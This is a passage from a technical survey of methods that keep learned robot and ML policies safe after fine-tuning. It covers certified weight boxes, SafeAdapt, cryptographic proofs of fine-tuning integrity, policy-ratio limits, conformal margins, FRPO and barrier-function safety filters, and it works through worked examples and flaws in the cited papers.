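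Training on the new task then needs one extra operation after each step, a projection that moves every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge. If a step takes the two-weight policy to (2.2, 4.4), where it would pick B, the projection changes the weights to (2.5, 4.4), where the sum is 0.3 and the policy picks A. This works with any data and any training algorithm. For two tasks from Split-MNIST, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for plain training.

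### How much room the boxes leave

A large box can still be useless for the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that worked best for the new task appeared early in the search. Later, the search kept increasing the box's total size by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, but it left the weights that mattered for the new task almost fixed.

They measured the effect on Split-MNIST, in the setting where the network must name any digit it has seen. After training inside the box for the first pair of digits, the network got only 20% of the second pair right. They then used a sample of the second task to find the weights that mattered for it, and froze the other 82.5%. With the search limited to the useful weights, accuracy on the second pair rose to 73%. Without such a sample, the best results were about 39%. These figures are averages over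 15 runs, and the results varied widely between runs. A robot's manufacturer may therefore need data from the owner's future task, or at least a good guess about it, to find a useful region.

Across all five tasks of Split-MNIST, the method had roughly the same average accuracy as methods without guarantees. Keeping up to 15,000 old images improved the results in the harder settings, because the team could then compute a new box around the latest weights. But computing a new box amounts to issuing a new certificate after the update, which requires the old data.

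The other experiments changed only a small part of each model. For Split-CIFAR, a similar test with photographs, the team trained a full image network on the first task, then fine-tuned only the classifier at its end. For the language-model experiments, they used five companies' models that turn a text into a list of numbers, and trained only a linear layer on those numbers. The layer first learned to recognize hate speech in one collection of comments, and the update adapted it to another collection. Further experiments adapted a classifier of positive and negative reviews from English to other languages. The guarantees for the original task were well above trivial, and accuracy on the new task was often close to that of elastic weight consolidation.

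These results are encouraging for small additions to a frozen model, but they give little evidence about fine-tuning all of a large model. For a single linear layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact worst case for each text, because each output has its own weights. The bounds become loose only when layers are stacked.

### A guarantee fitted to its own sample

The definition concerns the expected error on all possible inputs, but a computer can only measure the error on a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bridge the gap with Hoeffding's inequality. For a score between 0 and 1 and N independent examples, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than

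√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with a probability of at most β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points.

The inequality assumes that the box was chosen without looking at the sample. But the search uses the sample to choose the box, widening it until the score on those examples just meets the limit. The search will therefore exploit any peculiarity of the examples that permits a wider box, and new examples will tend to give a worse score. The text of *Provably Safe Model Updates* calls for examples held out from training, but the algorithm in its appendix computes the box on the training data. Even held-out examples lose their independence once the search has used them to choose the box.

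The manufacturer can solve this by computing the box on one sample, fixing it, and then computing its worst-case score on a second sample not used in the search. For a fixed box, each example has a single worst-case score, so the inequality applies to the average of these scores and covers every policy in the box at once. If the worst-case accuracy on 1,000 fresh examples is 90%, the certified figure is 86.1%. A manufacturer who saves ten boxes and lets the owner choose among them has to replace β with β/10, which lowers the figure to about 85%.

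For a robot, two problems remain. An average can hide consistent failures in rare situations, and fine-tuning changes which situations the robot meets.

### SafeAdapt: checking every dangerous state

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids both problems by listing the states instead of sampling them. It assumes a finite number of states and actions. For each state s and action a, a label U(s, a) is 1 if taking a in s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. An engineer can often write these labels as a rule, such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe", without a full model of the surroundings.

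A state is critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The method assumes that every critical state also has at least one safe action, so the robot can never be trapped. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every critical state. Since the list contains all critical states, this test does not depend on which of them the fine-tuned policy will visit.

The search for a box needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, the policy's most probable action there is certain to be safe when this total is above

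M / (1 + M).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Dividing the total by M shows that the safe actions have an average probability above 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M).
2. The unsafe actions share what is left, which is less than 1/(1 + M), so none of them can reach that value.
3. The most probable action is therefore a safe one.

The threshold is 1/2 with one safe action and 3/4 with three. When states have different numbers of safe actions, the method applies the largest threshold to every state.

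The converse is false. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.05, and two unsafe ones have 0.25 each. The safe total is 0.5, below the threshold of 2/3, but the most probable action is safe. This policy would be unsafe under Proposition 1(4) of *SafeAdapt* as printed. The proposition also conflicts with the paper's explanation, which calls low totals "inconclusive", and with an example in its appendix. The error doesn't affect the safety theorem, which uses only the direction proved above. But the threshold excludes some safe policies, so the box may be smaller than necessary.

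The rest follows the earlier method. A primal-dual search maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths while keeping the lowest safe total in any critical state above the threshold throughout the box. Training on the new task uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and clips every weight to its interval after each step. The guarantee for the source task therefore holds for every version of the policy during training, including the final one.

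### Holes and poisoned apples

The experiments use two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the policy must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the policy must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges the apples. Anisimov and colleagues first trained each source policy until it was safe in every critical state, then adapted it in three ways. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

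| World and method | Critical states handled safely, source task | Safe episodes, source task | Reward, source task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4: before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5: before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
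| Plain fine-tuning | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, plain fine-tuning made the policy unsafe in only 12% of the critical states, but nine of the ten policies fell into a hole, because a single bad decision on the route can cause a fall. SafeAdapt prevented this without losing any reward on the new task. On three other maps (4×4, 6×6 and 8×8 cells), every SafeAdapt policy stayed safe on the source task, while none of the plainly fine-tuned policies did. The box began to restrict learning on the largest map, where success on the new task fell to 88%, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

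The Poisoned Apple results show that a policy can stay safe while getting worse at its task. All three methods produced only safe episodes, so the certificate made no difference to safety along the routes that the policies took. With SafeAdapt, reward on the source task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, or by about one apple, the same as with plain fine-tuning. A robot that stands still would also pass this kind of certificate, if standing still is labelled safe.

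### From a grid to a robot

SafeAdapt meets many of the requirements for an advance guarantee. Its guarantee can be established before anyone chooses the new data, and it covers episodes of any length and any number of updates that keep the parameters inside the box. The guarantee's assumptions are much harder to meet in environments that aren't grids.

The 8×8 map has 64 cells, whereas an arm with seven joints, each divided into 100 positions, has 10¹⁴ configurations before counting speeds, loads or objects. If the policy takes camera images as input, the list would have to contain every image that might occur in a dangerous situation.

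A moving robot also needs more elaborate labels. In the earlier braking example, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs half a metre to stop. If it is 0.4 metres from the wall, no action is safe, which breaks the assumption that every critical state has at least one safe action. The engineer would also have to label as unsafe the actions that lead to such states, and the actions that lead to those, which requires a model of how the robot moves. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a safety filter's analysis, but leave this to future work.

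The theorem covers only a policy that always takes its most probable action. Reinforcement learning usually explores by sampling actions, so the theorem does not cover a robot that learns this way while it works. At the threshold for three safe actions, an unsafe action could still have a probability of almost 25%. If a robot sampled ten actions with that probability of an unsafe one each time, it would have about a 6% chance of avoiding every unsafe action.

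The certificate does not cover hazards that exist only in the new task, such as a hot plate in a new kitchen. Anisimov and colleagues assume that the policy always observes the true state, so their proof also does not cover sensor noise or a misleading image.

Disturbed observations could be included in the same calculation, at a price. If each of the two-weight policy's inputs may be wrong by up to 0.05, the smallest sum over all weights in the box and all disturbances is

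0.95(3 − α₁) − 0.55(4 + α₂) = 0.65 − 0.95α₁ − 0.55α₂.

The largest box now has half-widths of about 0.34 and 0.59, and its area is 60% smaller. The update to (2.6, 4.4) lies well inside the box computed for exact inputs, even though it shrinks the radius of tolerated disturbances from 0.2 to 0.078. A region computed without disturbances therefore gives no information about how robust the updated policy will be.

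### Why early layers hardly move

Interval arithmetic allows for the case where the errors of different neurons all push a sum in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1 and mixed signs, and each input is uncertain by r. The interval for its sum extends 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r to either side, while independent errors of size r would typically move the sum by only about r. If every layer is like this, the interval grows tenfold per layer, so a change to a weight three layers before the output widens the output interval about a thousand times as much as the same change in the last layer. In the digit network of Weng and colleagues, the certified change shrank by a factor of 11 to 28 with each step back from the output.

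A search for the largest box gives wide intervals to the last layers and very narrow ones to the early layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep enough network may become effectively frozen. Tighter bounding methods such as CROWN would help, but they take more computation, and a VLA has dozens of layers.

For robots, this favours methods such as *eRLT*, which train only light modules around a frozen VLA. A region for those modules would need bounds through only a few layers, though somebody would still have to list the inputs the modules could receive in dangerous situations. Low-rank updates throughout the network suit the method less well because they change the early layers as much as the late ones. Clipping the entries of the product BA one by one also generally destroys its low rank. The manufacturer could compute a box for A and B instead of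 for BA, but the bounds would still have to pass through all the later layers.

### Proving where an update lies without showing the weights

Somebody still has to check that the final weights lie inside the region, even if the owner or a closed fine-tuning service will not reveal them. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, offer cryptographic proofs for this situation. The party that trains the model publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then proves that the difference Δ between the original and the updated weights belongs to an agreed class. There are three kinds of proof:

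- For a limit on the norm, or overall size, of Δ, the prover multiplies its entries by random signs, adds them up and proves that the total is small. A large Δ would be likely to produce a large total in at least one of many repetitions.
- For a limit on rank, the proof represents the matrix Δ as a polynomial in two variables. If the rank is at most r, this polynomial is a sum of r products, each of one polynomial in the first variable and one in the second. The verifier compares the two sides at a random point, where a false equation almost never holds.
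- For a limit on the number of changed weights, the prover commits to a list of changes, and the verifier checks a random weighted sum of all the weights against it. An undeclared change almost always alters the sum.

For a language model with seven billion parameters, the complete proof took 8.2 minutes to produce and 0.31 seconds to check, and occupied 3.8 megabytes. That much time and storage would be acceptable for a VLA of similar size.

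The norm test is weaker than reported. Shang and Chen write that it almost always rejects an update more than 10% over the limit. But at their error probability of 2⁻³⁰, the printed formula accepts any total up to a threshold more than six times the limit. If Δ has rank one and exceeds the limit by 10%, its totals are typically about 1.1 times the limit. By the paper's inequality, the probability that 10,000 repetitions would catch such an update is less than one in a million. A manufacturer should therefore assume that an accepted update may be a few times larger than the stated limit.

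As Shang and Chen state, even a perfect proof of this kind establishes only how the weights changed, not how the robot will behave. For example, the weights of the two-weight policy form a matrix with a single row, so every possible update has rank one, including the one that turns (3, 4) into (−3, −4) and reverses every decision. Changing only the second weight, from 4 to 7, is a sparse update, but it makes the sum 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the policy picks B. A limit on the norm of the update is safe for this input only if it is below 0.89, the size of the smallest change that can flip the decision. Finding that number requires analysing the policy, because the cryptography does not provide it.

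A manufacturer could combine the two techniques by computing a safe box and then setting the norm limit for each layer to the narrowest half-width in that layer. No single weight can change by more than the norm of its layer's change, so any update within the limits lies inside the box, and the owner can prove this without revealing the weights. But the norm combines all the changes in a layer, so the limit is much stricter than the box. If the box allowed each weight in layer 7 of the digit network to change by 0.000002, the norm of the change to the entire layer could be no larger than 0.000002.

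## Limits on how far the adapted policy's behaviour may move

A safe region of weights is hard to compute for a deep network because the bounds loosen with every layer. The alternative is to limit how much the adapted policy's actions may differ from the certified policy's. The weights may then change in any way that keeps the actions within that limit, and the size of the network no longer matters.

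### A limit on the policy ratio

The policy ratio is the probability that the adapted policy takes an action in a given state, divided by the probability that the original policy takes it. If the original policy closes the gripper in some state with probability 0.10 and the adapted one does so with probability 0.12, the ratio is 1.2. For continuous actions, the ratio compares probability densities. SPoRt, the method of Cloete and colleagues, requires this ratio to be at most a chosen number α for every action in every state. It sets no lower limit, so the adapted policy may stop using an action altogether.

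The guarantee follows from the formula for a trajectory's probability, which multiplies the starting probability μ(s₀) by π(a | s) and p(s′ | s, a) for every step.

1. Both policies face the same starting distribution μ and the same rule p, so only the T factors π differ.
2. Each of these factors grows by at most α, so the probability of any one trajectory grows by at most α^T.
3. The probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that violate the property. Every term grows by at most α^T, and so does the sum.

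If the original policy violates the property with probability at most ε, the adapted policy therefore does so with probability at most

ε · α^T.

If 1,000 episodes pass without a failure, the failure probability is at most ε = 0.0069 at 99.9% confidence. With α = 1.01, α^T is 2.70 over 100 steps, and the new bound is about 0.019. Over 1,000 steps, α^T is about 21,000 and the bound is 145, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the bound below 5% over 1,000 steps would require an α of at most about 1.002.

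This guarantee holds in advance for every policy within the limit. The confidence stays at 99.9% because extending the guarantee from the original policy to the adapted one requires no sampling. The number of updates doesn't matter as long as the owner always compares the latest policy with the original. If the owner compares each update only with the previous one, the ratios multiply, so ten updates at 1.01 allow a total ratio of about 1.105.

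### Keeping a policy inside the limit

Ordinary fine-tuning would not respect such a limit, so SPoRt enforces it while the robot runs. At each step, both policies compute their action probabilities for the current state. A small optimization then finds the distribution closest to the adapted policy's among those that meet the limit, and the robot draws its action from this projected distribution. Closeness means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The projection takes milliseconds, and the robot can fall back on the original policy if the projection fails.

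Cloete and colleagues derive the projection for Gaussian policies, in which each component of the action follows its own bell curve. Let m₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of one component under the original policy, and m and σ those under the projected policy. The largest ratio is then

(σ₀/σ) · exp((m − m₀)² / (2(σ₀² − σ²))),

and with several components the method multiplies these terms together. The formula requires σ to be smaller than σ₀. If two bell curves have equal widths but different means, their ratio grows without limit towards one side, so the adapted policy has to vary its actions less than the original did.

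With α = 1.01, the formula allows the mean to move by only about 1% of σ₀, even with the best choice of σ. If an arm's commanded position varies with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, its average can shift by about 0.05 millimetres, and this limit applies to all components of the action combined. If the original policy always takes the same action, the adapted policy cannot differ from it, because any other action would have an infinite ratio. Cloete and colleagues therefore want the original policy to be fairly exploratory.

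Projected PPO is a variant of PPO for cases where the new policy has to learn on the robot itself. Only the projected policy acts during training, so the bound applies to each training episode as well. The algorithm also stops the trained network from drifting far from the projected policy, whose actions produced the training data.

### Advance bounds and observed violations

The experiments used a simulated robot that had to drive round a hazard to a goal. Cloete and colleagues kept T small by making the robot decide a tenth as often as the simulator's default and cutting the maximum episode from 100 decisions to 21, since the original policy needed only about 14. They then adapted this policy in two ways to reach the goal sooner. The first was to take a policy that had learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the hazard, and project it. The second was to train with Projected PPO.

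The advance bound rises from the original policy's 0.009 to 0.1 at α = 1.12 and reaches 1 at about α = 1.25. Over this range, 1,000 test episodes at each setting gave upper bounds of around 0.025 for both new policies. At α = 1 the projected policy is the original one, so the increase from 0.009 to around 0.025 comes from the smaller test (the original bound used some 10,000 episodes). There was no sign that violations became more frequent.

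At α = 100, the formula gives a number with 40 digits. The policy trained with Projected PPO still had an upper bound of 0.025, and it reached the goal in 12.0 steps on average instead of 14.0. The other policy took 11.3 steps, but its average path ran through the hazard. The advance bound is the same for both policies, since it depends only on ε, α and T. The bound also allows little improvement. At α = 1.12, where the guarantee has already weakened from 0.9% to 10%, the robot arrived only 2% sooner.

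### Why the bound grows so fast

The calculation allows every action on a violating trajectory to become α times as likely. But the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so they cannot all rise. Cloete and colleagues call this excess artificial probability, and the bound adds more of it at every step.

How pessimistic this bound is depends on how violations happen. Suppose a robot drops its load whenever it picks one bad action, which it does with the same small probability at each of 100 steps. If adaptation makes that action more likely by a factor of α = 1.01, the chance of a drop rises from 0.0069 to about 0.0070. The chance of a violation grows by the full factor α^T only if the violation takes a long run of particular actions, all of which have become more likely.

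For Gaussian policies, the formula for policy smoothing gives a much better result. Suppose the adapted policy keeps the original spread and its mean differs by at most d standard deviations in any state. The difference then acts like a disturbance of length d added to Gaussian noise at each step, with a total length of at most d√T. The argument of Kumar and colleagues covers disturbances that depend on everything that has happened so far, so it carries over from observations to actions. The chance of a violation is at most

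Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + d√T).

The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.0069.

| Steps, T | Ratio at most 1.01 | Same spread, mean moved by at most 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | none | 1.6% |

Both columns allow the mean to move by about the same amount, so the very large values in the first come from measuring change by its worst ratio. For a bound of 7.2%, the second formula lets the mean move by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 100 steps. This figure follows from a known theorem, but Cloete and colleagues did not test the method, and using it would require some way to keep the mean within the limit in every state.

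### Conformal prediction and what an update does to it

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a robot predicts the path of a person walking by. An engineer records 99 encounters and notes the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path in each. The 90th smallest of these distances becomes the margin. In a new encounter, there is at least a 90% chance that the person stays within this margin of the prediction.

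The proof doesn't require a model of how people walk. It assumes that the old and new encounters are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. The new encounter's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it doesn't exceed the margin.

Updating the policy breaks this condition. A pedestrian who crosses calmly in front of a slow car may hesitate or run when the car accelerates, so the errors recorded with the old policy no longer represent those to come. Recording new encounters changes the margin, which changes the car's plan and therefore the pedestrian's behaviour again.

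### Calibrating the limit from old data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such calibration to choose the limit on the policy ratio. It starts from a safe policy with recorded data and an optimized policy that nobody has run yet. It estimates the optimized policy's risk by multiplying each recorded loss by the policy ratio for the action that led to it.

Suppose the safe policy uses a quick grip 10% of the time and a careful grip otherwise. Quick grips fail 5% of the time and careful grips never fail, so the safe policy drops 0.5% of items. The optimized policy uses the quick grip 80% of the time, so its ratio for that grip is 8. Each drop recorded under the safe policy therefore counts eight times, which gives an estimated drop rate of 4%. If the owner tolerates 2.5%, the robot can use the quick grip up to half the time. Rejection sampling can achieve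 this without retraining. The optimized policy proposes grips, and the sampler accepts all the careful ones but only a quarter of the quick ones, which leaves equal numbers of each.

When data are limited, choosing the highest limit that looks safe favours limits whose risk has been underestimated. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the safest limit and raise it only while every value so far has met the owner's tolerance after a conservative correction. They prove that the resulting policy's average loss stays within that tolerance for a finite sample. Earlier conformal methods required the risk to rise steadily with the limit, whereas this proof requires the calibration to be stable when one data point changes.

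The three applications, none of which involves a robot, are controlling the share of false claims in answers to medical questions, choosing which data to collect under a constraint, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the system evaluated fewer designs that could not work.

The method is less pessimistic than SPoRt because it uses observed losses. But calibration requires the optimized policy's probabilities, so the manufacturer can't complete it before release. The method still avoids spending robot time on testing the new policy.

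Long episodes would be a problem here too, because a recorded episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If these ratios typically differ from one by about 10%, independently of each other, 10,000 recorded episodes of 100 steps are as informative as roughly 3,700 episodes of the new policy. If each episode has 1,000 steps, all 10,000 are less informative than a single episode of the new policy, because a few of them have nearly all the weight.

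### Adding a margin for the update

Two methods keep the conformal margin and enlarge it to allow for the update. In Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, the policy is a planned sequence of commands, and the margin is a radius around the predicted path of a pedestrian or another vehicle. Each update takes four steps:

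1. The robot carries out the current plan many times and records how far the others strayed from their predicted paths.
2. Calibration gives a radius q that covers at least 90% of future runs under the current plan, with 95% confidence. For this confidence it takes a stricter percentile, about the 94th with 1,000 runs.
3. The next radius must be at least q + K·c, where c is the largest change in any command and K limits how far the others' paths can move for each unit of change.
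4. The planner computes a new plan that stays clear of the enlarged region.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on each other, because the change in the plan depends on the new radius. A search can find a radius that satisfies both. There is also a direct formula if the planner's commands change by at most L for each unit of radius. Let κ = K·L, which must be below 1. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

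(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the radius r started at 8 metres. The first calibration gave a q of about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates it was close to 1 metre. If q is larger than r, a similar formula widens the radius.

The guarantee applies to the next policy before it runs, but only to one update at a time. Each calibration has a 5% chance of being misleading. Over 20 updates these chances add up to 100%, so the method offers no assurance that all 20 margins were valid. For 95% confidence in all 20, an engineer would have to run each calibration at 99.75% confidence.

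### The car, the pedestrian and the quadcopters

In the planning method's first case study, a pedestrian moves away from a simulated car, and the predictor deliberately ignores this reaction. With the enlarged radius, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region in at least the required 90% of runs while the radius shrank to about 0.78. When the team recalibrated after every update but left out the term K·c, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan stopped changing. A radius of about 0.54, calibrated once and never revised, also covered almost none of the runs.

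The quadcopter study is weaker evidence. All the methods avoided every collision, even those that ignored the update, since the other five drones had learned to keep out of the way. The calibration also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for all five drones at once. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute a 90% radius for each drone and take the largest, "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents". But if each drone exceeds that radius in a different 10% of the runs, all five stay within it only half the time. The measured coverage did stay above 90%, but calibrating on the largest error among the five in each run would fix the problem.

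### When a larger margin causes the accident

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, applies the idea to controllers that rely on an imperfect model of the robot. These controllers use barrier functions to stay safe or Lyapunov functions to stay stable, with a margin r for the model's error. The calibration records the largest model error in each run.

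One example shows how ordinary calibration can turn a safe system into an unsafe one. Let x be a robot's distance from a wall. The model predicts that a positive command u moves the robot away from the wall, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive command moves it closer. During calibration the command is fixed at −0.3, and the robot moves safely away. Because the model has the direction wrong, the recorded errors are large, and the 90% margin comes to about 1.34. To allow for this error, the controller commands at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which is positive near the wall. From every starting distance between 0 and 1, the robot hits the wall within two seconds. A larger margin would only drive it toward the wall faster.

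The proposed method adds a bound on how much the model error can grow when the controller changes. The table shows results from the last round of two simulated studies, balancing a pendulum and steering through a maze of 17 round obstacles. The required coverage was 90%.

| Study and margin | Final margin | Runs in which the margin covered the model error | Stable or collision-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
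| Pendulum: no margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance for the update | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with the allowance | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze: no margin | 0 | not reported | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance for the update | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with the allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

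In the maze, only the full method met the coverage requirement, with a margin just 2% larger than that of plain recalibration. But all three kinds of margin prevented every collision, so the study is better evidence for the statistical claim than for a safety benefit. A third study, with a single quadcopter flying between columns, shows that recalibration can improve performance. The margin from the first calibration was so large that the quadcopter got stuck, while the updated margin let it fly through.

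In these studies an update changes only the margin, a single number that determines the controller. Fine-tuning, however, can change a network's action in each state independently. To apply the theorem to a fine-tuned network, the manufacturer would need to know the largest change in its action over all the states the robot could reach. The robot could limit this change to c by keeping the old policy on board and moving each new action to within a distance c of the old policy's action. The manufacturer would then know beforehand that a margin of q + K·c is enough for every update limited in this way.

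### New surroundings, hidden probabilities and unknown reactions

SPoRt's bound assumes that the robot's surroundings respond as they did before. Cloete and colleagues also prove a version for changed conditions, which multiplies the bound by one ratio for the starting states and another for the dynamics at every step. The starting ratio often leaves a usable bound because it is applied only once. If an owner always starts the robot in a part of the room where a tenth of the test episodes began, the starting ratio is 10 and a bound of 0.0069 becomes 0.069. The dynamics ratio rarely leaves a usable bound. With a heavier load, the arm can end up in a position that the same command never produced before, and the ratio is then infinite. Random noise in the motion doesn't solve this, because the ratio of two bell curves with equal widths and different centres is unbounded.

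The calibration of Prinster and colleagues also assumes a stationary environment. The two margin methods allow people and vehicles to react to a new policy, as long as the way they react stays the same. A new gripper or a busier kitchen would require new data with either approach.

Ratio limits also require both policies' action probabilities. A VLA that writes its actions as a sequence of tokens, as OpenVLA does, computes a probability for each token. But many robot policies use diffusion or flow models, which start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk of actions over several steps. Sampling from these models is easy, but calculating the probability of a particular chunk takes a lot of computation or can only be done approximately. With a diffusion model, one could treat each refinement step as a separate decision with a known Gaussian probability. Ten refinement steps per chunk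 would make T ten times as large, which would raise α^T to the tenth power. A customer of a closed fine-tuning service would also depend on the company to run the projection, because the projection needs both policies' probabilities at every step.

The weak point of the margin methods is K, the sensitivity of the surroundings. The planning paper's formula for K grows exponentially with the horizon if small differences between two paths can widen at each step. For the simulated pedestrian over 50 steps, the formula gives a K of about 190, assuming the car never comes closer than 0.8. A change of 0.01 in the car's velocity commands would then require an extra margin of 1.9, although it moves the car by at most 0.05. If the car and the pedestrian could meet at the same point, no finite K would be enough, because the direction in which the pedestrian backs away would flip.

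Both papers therefore allow K to be estimated from data. The control paper sets κ to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 in its experiments, and only 0.3 meets the theorem's condition that κ be below one third for the margin to converge. A real pedestrian may ignore a car up to a certain speed and jump aside just above it. An estimate from slower runs would then make K too small, and the margin would fail at the first update that took the car past that speed.

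### Training a policy to tolerate later changes

A developer can also prepare a policy for fine-tuning without proving anything about the result. FRPO, from Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, does this for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of the current policy. FRPO instead tries to maximize the lowest average reward among all policies within a certain KL divergence of the current one. For a fixed λ, this comes down to maximizing

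−λ · ln E[exp(−r/λ)],

where r is the reward, together with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is the risk-averse measure that Li, Panda and Xiang used for their certificates, with β = −1/λ, so training favours policies whose reward is consistently high.

The team trained a mathematical language model with seven billion parameters by the ordinary method and by FRPO. Both versions solved 73.0% of the test problems. After fine-tuning on computer code, the ordinary version solved 42.3% and the FRPO version 64.5%, while their coding scores were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%. The 64.5% is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of seven settings of λ, but the other six also beat the ordinary method, with scores from 44.5% to 63.1%. In separate experiments, FRPO helped models keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or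 arithmetic problems.

FRPO does not produce a certificate. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose the permitted divergence by observing how far typical fine-tuning runs move the model, and nothing prevents an owner's fine-tuning from exceeding it. The limit is also an average over prompts, so a model could change completely on a few of them and still satisfy it. Training raises an estimate of the worst case but does not compute a lower bound on it.

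If the approach works for robots, it could make violations rise more slowly after an update. SPoRt's guarantee would not improve, because it gives the same bound to any two policies with the same violation rate before fine-tuning, even if fine-tuning affects them differently.

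## Guarantees that hold whatever the learned policy does

Safe parameter regions and ratio limits both restrict how an owner may change the policy. The alternative is to permit every update and base the guarantee on a part of the robot that fine-tuning does not change. This part can be a filter that corrects the policy's commands, a small verified network that picks the final action, or a control structure that keeps the robot stable whatever the learned component does.

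### The barrier condition

A safety filter checks each command on its way from the policy to the motors and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest command that meets a safety condition. (Researchers often call the filter a shield, especially when the robot chooses from a short list of actions.) Many filters for robot arms take their condition from a control barrier function. As in the proofs about fixed controllers, a function B gives each state a number that is non-negative where the robot is safe. The filter requires

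dB/dt ≥ −αB,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger B is large and may fall quickly. As B approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too, so B never becomes negative if it starts non-negative. For most robots, dB/dt depends linearly on the command u once the state is fixed. Finding the nearest permitted command is then a quadratic program,

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dB/dt ≥ −αB,

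which a computer can solve in milliseconds.

The braking robot from the earlier proof had the barrier function B = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest braking. If the command a is the acceleration towards the wall, then d falls at the rate v and v rises at the rate a, so

dB/dt = −v − va/b,

and the condition becomes a ≤ b(αB/v − 1). Suppose that v is 2 metres per second, b is 4, α is 2, and the policy wants to speed up with a = 1.

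| Distance to the wall | B | Highest permitted a | Command executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 m | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The filter leaves the command unchanged at 2 metres, brakes at half strength at 1 metre and brakes fully at half a metre. While B is non-negative, the filter never requires more than full braking, so the program always has a solution.

This calculation doesn't use the policy's parameters, so the guarantee covers every policy, even one trained to hit the wall, and the set U of permitted updates contains every parameter vector. But the set F of permitted dynamics is no larger than before. With the heavy load that reduced b to 3.2, a robot that starts full braking half a metre from the wall at 2 metres per second hits it at about 0.9 metres per second. An owner who fine-tunes the robot for heavier parts must also change b in the filter.

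### Filters on vision-language-action models

In 2025, Hu and colleagues proposed VLSA, which applies a barrier filter to VLAs. A vision-language model identifies the object the arm is most likely to hit, depth cameras locate it, and the system encloses it in an ellipsoid that the gripper must not enter. The filter protects only the gripper, and it fixes the ellipsoid at the start of the episode. Hu and colleagues also introduced SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to a standard set of simulated tasks.

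Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extend the protection to the whole arm and to whatever it is holding. Their system works in four steps:

1. It builds a three-dimensional map of the occupied space from the sensors.
2. It solves Poisson's equation over the free space, with the value zero on every obstacle's surface. The solution is smooth and positive everywhere in between, so it can serve as the barrier function.
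3. It imposes the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points, so that no part of the arm can touch anything in the gaps.
4. When the gripper picks something up, it adds points around the held object.

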